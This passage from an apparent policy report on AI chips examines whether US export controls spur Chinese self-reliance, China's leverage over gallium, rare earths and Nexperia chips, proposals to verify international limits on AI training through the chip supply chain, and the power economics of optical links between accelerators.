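The usual reply to Steinfeld is that China was pursuing self-reliance long before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about $20 billion in 2014, another of about $27 billion in 2019, and a third of about $40 billion after the 2022 controls. The second fund was 35 percent larger than the first, and the third was 48 percent larger than the second, a modest acceleration. These figures exclude local subsidies and tax breaks. Steinfeld accepts that Beijing would have backed the industry whatever the United States did, and claims only that the controls influenced how much it invested and in what.

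American pressure began before 2022, which weakens the reply. The second fund came after the ZTE ban, so only the policies of 2014 to 2017 show what Beijing would have done unprovoked. Money also doesn't guarantee results. In 2020, 22,000 Chinese firms, including some in seafood and online gambling, registered as chip companies to qualify for subsidies.

McGuire's stronger reply is that the controls should be judged by the gap in total computing power. Even in the high case, Huawei's output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China can become more self-reliant every year and still fall further behind, as it has so far, because Nvidia's chips improve faster and TSMC makes more of them. SMIC and Huawei are growing quickly, but the controls have deprived China of much more computing power than they have led it to create.

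CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to train a leading model. A year's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would supply a very large cluster if the government sent it all to one company. But half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which are designed for processing prompts, and other customers need chips to run the models they already have. CSIS also expects the largest training runs to need millions of chips by 2030, at which point concentrating a small supply would no longer be enough.

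Steinfeld's argument is mostly about the 2030s, so it could still prove right. The clearest sign would be a rise in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, using SMIC dies and Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese memory to be about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it reached 5 percent by then, the forecasts behind McGuire's case would be badly wrong. Even in an optimistic Epoch scenario for 2030, Huawei makes only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

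A rising share still wouldn't prove that the controls caused it. To test this, researchers could compare machines the United States restricts with similar ones it doesn't, such as those for bonding stacked chips. If Chinese toolmakers gain customers much faster in the restricted categories, the controls are speeding their growth. If they gain at the same rate in both, Beijing's policy is the more likely cause. It would also help to know how much of SMIC's new 7 nm capacity runs on Chinese machines, because capacity built on imported ones is still vulnerable to further bans.

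The state-run Global Times goes further than Steinfeld. In Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, industry observers call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, lifting the controls now would give China more computing power without making it less determined to replace American chips, even though the controls may have helped start the shift.

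## China's hold over gallium, rare earths and basic chips

The United States and its allies depend on China for several metals as heavily as China depends on them for chips. China produces 99 percent of the world's newly extracted gallium and refines more than 90 percent of its rare earths. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, some car factories stopped production within two months, and the United States withdrew some of its own export controls to get supplies moving again. As of December 2026, China's broadest restrictions are on hold under a truce that expires in January.

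### What the metals do

Most chips are made of silicon, but gallium arsenide and gallium nitride work better at high frequencies and high power, and they can give off light. Manufacturers use them in phone amplifiers, radars, lasers and LEDs. Schnebele (2026) notes in *Gallium*, an annual US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, that many military systems have no effective substitute for these compounds. Germanium is used in infrared lenses, optical fibre and some high-speed silicon chips. Photonic chips need both gallium and germanium.

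The rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium is used to make the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets working when they get hot. Electric cars, guided missiles and fighter jets need these magnets.

An AI chip contains hardly any rare earths, but the machines used to make it rely on them. Motors with rare-earth magnets move the wafer inside a lithography machine, and a coating of yttrium oxide protects the chambers of etching machines from plasma. A cut-off would therefore affect chipmakers mainly by making new machines and spare parts harder to get.

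### Why refining matters more than ore

Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production. A tonne of bauxite, the main aluminium ore, contains about 50 grams of gallium, which a refinery can recover with extra equipment. American companies used about 19,000 kg of gallium in 2025, the amount in 380,000 tonnes of bauxite. A large refinery processes several million tonnes of bauxite a year.

Many countries could therefore produce gallium, but few find it profitable. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all stopped between 2013 and 2016. In 2025 China produced about 900,000 kg, Russia 6,000 and Japan 3,000. China can make 1.6 million kg a year, so it could flood the market if a new competitor appeared.

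China's lead in rare earth mining is smaller. Its mines produced 270,000 tonnes in 2025, against 51,000 in the United States and 29,000 in Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That is 60 to 70 percent of world output, depending on the estimate. But *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* puts China's share of refining above 90 percent and of finished magnets close to 90. Until April 2025, the largest American mine, Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its output to China for refining.

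Refining is difficult because the metals are so alike. The usual method is to mix a solution of several rare earths with an organic liquid that absorbs one of them slightly more readily than its neighbour, and then repeat the step:

ratio after n stages = starting ratio × βⁿ

Here β is the improvement at each stage. If β is 1.5 and the two metals start in equal amounts, reaching 99.99 percent purity takes 23 stages. A real plant has hundreds, because it must separate many metals while losing little of each. It also uses a lot of acid and leaves toxic waste, which is one reason other countries were willing to leave the work to China. In 2023 China banned exports of its refining technology.

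### From gallium licences to foreign-made goods

China's first controls, which took effect in August 2023, required exporters of gallium and germanium to get a licence and name the final user. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

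Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kg, although that ban was in force until November. Japan and Russia together produced only 9,000 kg, so China probably supplied much of the rest through other countries. The average import price rose by about 30 percent, to $580 a kilogram, which cost American buyers only about $3.5 million extra.

Teer (2025) concluded that China would have to cut exports to almost every country to hurt the United States. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

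China was slow to grant licences. MiningSee reports that by September China had approved only 19 of the 141 applications counted by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, and that applicants had to disclose sensitive technical data. It also reports that magnet exports to the United States fell 92 percent, presumably in the worst month rather than over the whole year. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

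Prices confirm that licensing caused the shortage and that China had plenty of dysprosium for anyone with permission to export it. Press reports put dysprosium oxide in Europe at about $850 a kilogram that May, roughly three times its level a month earlier. Yet *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) puts the average export price for the year at $239, slightly less than in 2024.

On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader rules, which added five more rare earths. They also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. A product made and sold outside China could need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 percent for controlled content. Like the foreign direct product rule, the Chinese rules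 applied to goods made abroad with certain Chinese technology. Officials would review sales case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nm or below.

China suspended the rules before most of the foreign provisions took effect, so it never had to enforce them. Tracing a few grams of dysprosium through several factories would have been hard. But a foreign manufacturer that ignored the rules would have risked losing its supply, and that threat might have made many comply.

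### The deals of 2025 and the truce in 2026

In May 2025 the United States and China agreed to reduce tariffs, and American officials expected rare earth exports to recover. When they didn't, the United States halted sales of chip design software and some jet engine technology to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to issue licences and the United States let those sales resume. In July the United States also agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the deal over magnets.

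Arcesati argues in *Avoiding a race to the bottom* that China's control of raw materials forced these concessions. Lifting the software and engine halts is weak evidence for this, because the United States had imposed them in retaliation for the rare earth shortage. The H20 is better evidence, because the United States had restricted it on security grounds. Giving up a security control in exchange for magnets was new, though Nvidia's lobbying also contributed to the decision.

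The next round began on September 29, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China announced its October rules ten days later, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to suspend the American ownership rule and China's October rules for a year. The United States also halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods, and China suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States.

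In November 2026 both governments extended these suspensions by about two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the ownership rule on hold until January 10, 2027. China's suspension of its October rules ends on the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its suspension of the gallium ban ends slightly later, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

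| Chinese control | Began | Applies to | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | All countries | In force |
| Ban on dual-use (civilian and military) goods for military users | December 2024 | United States | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | December 2024 | United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
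| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | All countries | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | All countries | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The truce left the April 2025 licence requirements in place, although China began giving some exporters general licences that cover many shipments. Shortages have continued. Political Wire's *Control of Rare Earths Looms Over Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from September that manufacturers in the United States, Europe, Japan and India had complained for months of trouble getting enough rare earths.

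### Nexperia and the five-cent chip

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes some of the simplest chips, such as diodes and single transistors, many of which sell for a few cents. In 2025 it made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 percent of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that paid more than 30 billion yuan for it between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

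Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the new American ownership rule would also restrict Nexperia. Dutch court documents show that American officials warned in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. On September 30, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government cited poor governance and a risk to Europe's chip supply and invoked the Goods Availability Act, which let it block company decisions. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's votes under independent control.

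China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28 and also reduced output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the cost to its annual profit at about 150 billion yen, or $1 billion. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test replacements before relying on them in brakes or airbags. Testing can take months, and many carmakers had only a few weeks' supply.

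In November China began exempting chips for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia stayed divided, because its headquarters had already stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and its Chinese units began working independently. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia regard those units as effectively under Wingtech's control. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the Chinese units.

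Wingtech is suing for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia, and a Dongguan court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliated equipment maker. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion and alleges that they built a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claim. On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to 300 million euros.

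The Dutch government had intervened partly to protect Europe's chip supply, but within a month its action had led to a shortage. China's gains are also doubtful. Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and customers now have a reason to avoid chips packaged in China. Still, the episode gave China an easy way to put pressure on Europe, and it could do the same with other older types of chip as its factories take more of that market.

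### Materials run out faster than machines

Unlike the tools that American controls mostly withhold, the materials and parts that China withholds get used up.

| Product withheld | How soon it hurt | Ability to stockpile | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Little effect in 40 days | Installed copies keep running | Years for the newest chips |
| Lithography machines | Gradually | Installed machines keep running | Mid-to-late 2030s |
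| High-bandwidth memory | After more than a year | China bought 13 million stacks in advance | Chinese production just beginning |
| Gallium | Higher prices, few known stoppages | Cheap and easy | A few years |
| Rare earth magnets | Within two months | Difficult | Around 2035 for most projects |
| Nexperia's chips | Within four weeks | Easy, but carmakers held little | More than a year so far |

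China's leverage is therefore more useful in bargaining, because the other government can feel the effects while talks are still going on. American controls work more slowly and are better suited to denying China technology.

Stockpiling gallium could weaken China's leverage at little cost, since a year's American consumption costs about $11 million at 2025 prices. The United States imported only about 100 tonnes of heavy rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, which would cost about $100 million even at the price of terbium, the most expensive of them. But most users need finished magnets in particular shapes, and a stockpile of terbium oxide doesn't help a carmaker if only Chinese factories can turn it into magnets.

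Johnston lists no American government stockpile of heavy rare earths as of early 2026. In February 2026, the United States announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals with about $12 billion in funding, most of it from a government loan.

### Does China now deter new American controls?

China's hold over these supplies appears to restrain American export controls. The strongest evidence is that the Trump administration suspended the ownership rule and the Commerce Department went months without adding a Chinese company to the Entity List. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House presented a Chinese promise to address American concerns about rare earth shortages as one of the trip's achievements.

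Teer (2026) argues in *Beijing's critical raw material weapon* that China also uses its controls to gather intelligence on foreign industries and to deter governments from acting against its core interests. The EUISS, the EU research institute that published the study, notes that China's exports of most materials rose again in late 2025, though not to their previous levels. A complete cut-off would have pushed other countries into an all-out search for alternatives. Partial supply keeps buyers dependent and makes new mines harder to finance.

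However, the deterrent has not stopped every new American measure. In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled several leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. China retaliated by banning dual-use exports to ten American companies, including MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass (Seth 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). In November the United States still restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule. The Commerce Department, which had been holding back, may have been overruled.

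China threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension of the gallium ban. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that letting the suspension expire would have been an easy way to retaliate. Xi Jinping wants stable relations with the United States before a party congress in 2027, and Chinese analysts quoted in the article say he is keeping the option to respond later. China's leverage seems to make American officials more cautious about new controls without giving China a veto over them. The chip bills before Congress will test that leverage further, because they would make it harder for a president to trade the controls away.

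### How soon Western supply can grow

New producers have often failed because China could undersell them. In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to protect MP Materials from this by guaranteeing it a ten-year price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals, nearly twice the market price at the time. It also bought a stake in the company and lent it $150 million for a plant to separate heavy rare earths. In Australia, Lynas expects to increase its rare earth output from about 12,000 tonnes in 2025 to 16,000 in 2026, and analysts expect Iluka to start production in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026).

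These projects will reduce China's share slowly. In the forecasts that S&P Global collected, it falls from 68 percent of output in 2026 to 63 percent in 2030. At that rate, China would still account for half of output in 2040. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China cut off its rare earths in 2010, and it took more than a decade to reduce its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Teer expects the problem to be worse in five years than it is now, according to an EUISS summary of a podcast interview.

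That seems too pessimistic for gallium. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes Alcoa's plan to extract about 100 tonnes a year at its Wagerup refinery in Western Australia, five times what American companies use. One successful plant, with guaranteed buyers to protect it from a price war, could end American dependence on Chinese gallium within a few years.

Heavy rare earths and magnets will take longer. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* forecasts that most new projects will reach full scale only around 2035. Weapons account for a small part of American demand, so the government could secure supply for arms makers much earlier by giving them the first output, but carmakers would remain exposed for longer. On these forecasts, Western countries would end much of their dependence on Chinese magnets at about the time China began making its own advanced DUV machines in quantity.

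## Proposals to use the chip supply chain to enforce limits on AI

Several researchers want governments to jointly use the chip chokepoints they have so far used against each other, to check that nobody trains an AI system beyond an agreed limit. The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. But it would need some of the same tools that the United States wants for catching chip smugglers.

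### From counting chips to limiting training

These proposals rely on chip production being concentrated in a few places. TSMC makes most AI processors, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories able to make chips below 14 nm in 2023. Inspectors at those sites could count almost every new AI chip and track it through packaging and server assembly to a registered data centre. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a developer who couldn't get unregistered ones would struggle to train such a model in secret.

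Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that nuclear inspectors face a wider supply chain than the one for AI chips. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

Most of the proposed limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The number of chips determines how long a run of a given size takes:

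training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists other bans at 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training achieves half of that. The table shows how soon clusters of different sizes would reach each limit.

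| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A ban at 10²⁷ operations would mainly affect the owners of enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. A ban at 10²⁴ would be much stricter. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used three times that many operations to train its V3 model. Inspectors would also have to find much smaller clusters, because a secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks.

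### What the proposals would monitor

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and each have a veto. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices) into declared data centres. They would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

Inspectors would start monitoring new chips where companies make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, and stop when the chips reach a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. For Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state, Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections under a three-way agreement with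 the agency and the United States.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting in which the owner logs how each chip spends its time. Inspectors rerun some of the logged work on computers that both sides trust, and check that the unexplained hours are too few for a banned run. Another method puts chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still send text answers to users, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world as evidence of how the chips are used.

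Belfield would allow the most advanced training to continue under supervision. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would set safety standards and check compliance, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT would stop members from selling large quantities of the best chips to countries that did not meet the standards. A chip registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC's reports would also cover AMD's chips, but the list leaves out Huawei and SMIC. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

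*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a plan to stop making new AI chips altogether. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a factory had closed, without knowing what any chip was computing. But some of the same factories make phone chips, so governments would have to stop making those too or send inspectors in.

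### Which tools exist

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives some examples.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registries, checking a chip's location by its response time |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into chips |
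| Speculative | Chips that begin a large run only after several governments approve it |

The tools best suited to a treaty between rivals are mostly the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely. If that work began in 2026, it would finish between 2031 and 2034. In Ansari's rough scenarios, chipmaking may stay concentrated enough to impose such mechanisms only until between 2032 and 2036. Scher and Thiergart argue, however, that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. A treaty could therefore start sooner if governments accepted more intrusive inspections.

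Location checks are the closest to use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method of checking a chip's location as highly effective and think exporters could introduce it in about a year. Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking built into hardware a low readiness rating in 2025. The ratings differ partly because each group had a different opponent in mind. Most smugglers can't extract a secret key from a chip, but a state laboratory might, and could then use the key to answer the server's challenges from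 somewhere else.

The Chip Security Act could be the first large test of location checks if Congress passes it. The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

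Physical inspections have weaknesses too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works.

### Chips already sold

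Tracking new chips does nothing about the millions already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that this problem won't fade as new chips outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right for a limit as low as 10²⁴, since 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. Some of these were probably smuggled. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

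Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. One with 1,000 has the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones.

For clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips, then, inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and police work. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can require owners to report their chips and investigate those who don't. This should work against private owners, but Scher's team concedes that a government could undermine the search in its own country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that small secret data centres might escape detection, but argues that monitoring would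 still keep banned methods out of the largest data centres.

Belfield adds that stockpiled chips soon become outdated. This is a good answer if the goal is to keep a country from competing with the best models. But the draft treaty sets a fixed limit on training, and old chips can be used to exceed it as easily as when they were new, so a hidden stockpile would become harmless only as the chips wore out.

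### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written by one of the treaty's drafters, cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Developers could then match what now takes 10²⁴ operations with 10²² in about 14 months at the fastest rate, or just over four years at the slowest. A cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody would have to declare, can do 10²² operations in a week.

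The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be much less effective if AI could do the research itself, and AI companies are trying hard to build such AI.

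Existing dangerous models would be even harder to control. A model trained on 10,000 chips can run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove that its owner has deleted every copy. The draft would let people keep using existing models because those of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. Today's models are far more capable, so a treaty signed now might also have to monitor how people use them, and the chip supply chain would help much less with that.

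### Keeping the supply chain concentrated

Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it even if they don't plan to limit AI now. Barnett proposes using export controls on chipmaking machines to stop more countries from building advanced factories, or at least allowing sales only to countries whose future governments are likely to accept inspections. The draft treaty would also restrict sales of machines, requiring both American and Chinese approval, though members could normally buy chips from each other. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after that country left the treaty.

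This advice doesn't conflict with building fabs in Arizona, because the United States would presumably be a member. China is the problem, because Huawei's expected output for 2026, though small beside Nvidia's, is still 55,000 times the treaty's 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain and still consider monitoring feasible. If China agreed, inspectors would have only a few more sites to visit, because its production is concentrated too, but without its consent they already can't count every new AI chip.

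Tighter controls could also wear away the concentration they are meant to protect. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own chipmaking. (Ansari doesn't assess optical computing, which could change what inspectors need to count.)

### Power and consent

All these plans give a few governments power over everyone else's access to AI. Belfield admits that the Secure Chips Agreement could seem as unfair as the NPT, which allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons. The reply is that American controls already restrict chip sales around the world, and the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to qualify.

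Scher and colleagues respond to a related worry, that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Other governments might see the treaty as two powers rationing an important technology. Off-switches would strengthen that objection. Some researchers propose that a majority of a group of governments should control the switches, but nobody has worked out the details.

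The hardest problem is that the United States is trying to deny chips to China, the country whose consent it would most need. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by reducing the number of governments with many chips. But if China stayed outside the agreement, as Belfield expects, the agreement couldn't limit what Chinese companies trained on Chinese chips. The draft treaty includes China and would largely stop denying it chips, since China could normally buy them from other members. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

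Access to American chips may be a weak incentive, since Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington licensed in 2026. China would probably value chipmaking machines more, but the United States could still veto those sales. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on fear, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten both countries, so both would have reason to stop it. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those treaties didn't require either side to depend on the other's suppliers.

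Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test tools for a later treaty. This would save development time, but China might not trust tracking tools first built to enforce American controls against it. Chinese regulators were suspicious of the H20 before any law required Nvidia to track its chips.

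## Optical links between chips

Light already carries most of the data that moves between racks in an AI data centre. The American chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia now make network switches with the optical parts beside the chip instead of at the edge of the machine. Optical links, which do no arithmetic themselves, let a company join hundreds of accelerators into one system. That is especially useful to Huawei, which can't buy the best accelerators and has to use many weaker ones.

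### Why copper limits large systems

Fast signals fade quickly in copper. At high frequencies the current crowds into the surface of the wire, where it meets more resistance, and the insulation absorbs part of the signal. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

share of signal power that arrives = 10^(−loss ÷ 10)

An electrical signal in a copper cable shrinks exponentially with distance. If a tenth of it remains after one metre, a hundredth remains after two. At 200 gigabits a second per lane, copper reaches two metres at most, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). In optical fibre, more than 90 percent of the light remains after a kilometre.

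The two-metre limit determines how Nvidia builds its racks. Each Blackwell accelerator sends 7.2 terabits (Tbit) a second to the others in its rack through NVLink, nine times as much as it sends to the rest of the data centre. NVLink runs on copper, so Nvidia has to fit all 72 accelerators into one rack and supply the power and cooling there. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, doubles the data rate by sending signals both ways over the same wires at once. Doubling it again would be harder, because faster signals fade over shorter distances.

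### How an optical link works

An optical link has four main parts:

1. A laser produces a steady beam.
2. A modulator varies the beam's brightness to match the data. Nvidia uses a tiny ring beside the channel that carries the light. The ring traps light of one wavelength, and a small voltage changes which wavelength that is, so the beam gets brighter or dimmer.
3. A fibre carries the light to the other chip.
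4. A photodetector turns the light back into an electric current, which an amplifier strengthens.

The fastest links use four levels of brightness instead of two, so each pulse carries two bits and a 200 Gbit/s lane needs 100 billion pulses a second. A fibre can also carry several wavelengths at once, each with its own data.

Most data centres use plug-in optical modules, which slot into the front of a switch or server. The electrical signal crosses 15 to 30 cm of circuit board to reach the module and can lose up to 22 dB on the way, according to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*. A 22 dB loss leaves 0.6 percent of the signal's power. The module therefore needs a signal processor to clean up the data, and that processor can use half of the module's power.

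Co-packaged optics puts the modulator and detector in the same package as the chip. The loss falls to about 4 dB, so 40 percent of the signal power arrives and the link can do without the signal processor. The laser usually stays in a separate, replaceable unit, because lasers fail often and heat makes them fail sooner. (Near-packaged optics is a compromise, with removable optical parts close to the chip but on their own base.)

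Lightmatter, an American start-up, puts the optics underneath the chips. Its Passage M1000, announced in 2025, is an interposer of more than 4,000 mm² with built-in optical channels. Data can enter the optical layer from anywhere under a chip, whereas ordinary connections have to run through the chip's edge, where space is limited. Blackwell moves about 0.4 Tbit/s across each millimetre of its edge.

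### The power a link uses

The power of a link is its data rate multiplied by the energy it spends on each bit:

link power = data rate × energy per bit

Companies usually publish the power, so the table works backwards to the energy, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule).

| Source of the figures | Data rate | Plug-in module | Co-packaged | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, current | 1.6 Tbit/s | 25 W | 5 W | 15.6 and 3.1 pJ |
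| Nvidia, earlier | 1.6 Tbit/s | 30 W | 9 W | 18.8 and 5.6 pJ |
| Patel and colleagues' estimate | 0.8 Tbit/s | 16–17 W | 4–5 W | About 21 and 6 pJ |
| Meta's test of a Broadcom switch | 0.8 Tbit/s | 15 W | 5.4 W | 18.8 and 6.8 pJ |

If Nvidia replaced the copper in a Blackwell rack with plug-in optical modules, each accelerator would need about 112 watts for its links (7.2 × 10¹² bits per second × 15.6 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, on Nvidia's current figures). With the same power again at the switch end, the links for all 72 accelerators would need 16 kilowatts (kW), more than a tenth of the rack's total power. Co-packaged optics would need 3.2 kW on Nvidia's figures and 7 kW on Meta's. Nvidia's preference for copper inside the rack is therefore understandable, but co-packaging makes it feasible to spread those 72 accelerators, or many more, over several racks.

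Between racks, where data centres already use optics, the saving is smaller than the fivefold difference suggests. Patel and colleagues estimate that the network uses 9 percent of the power of a large Blackwell cluster. Co-packaged switches would reduce that by 23 percent, or 2 percent of the cluster's total.

The saving roughly doubles if larger switches let the operator remove a layer of the network. With k ports on each switch and L layers, a network can connect at most

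2 × (k ÷ 2)^L

accelerators. Two layers of 128-port switches connect 8,192, while two layers of 512-port switches, the size of Nvidia's largest co-packaged model, connect 131,072. Even so, the operator saves only about 4 percent of the cluster's power and 7 percent of its cost.

### What is in use in 2026

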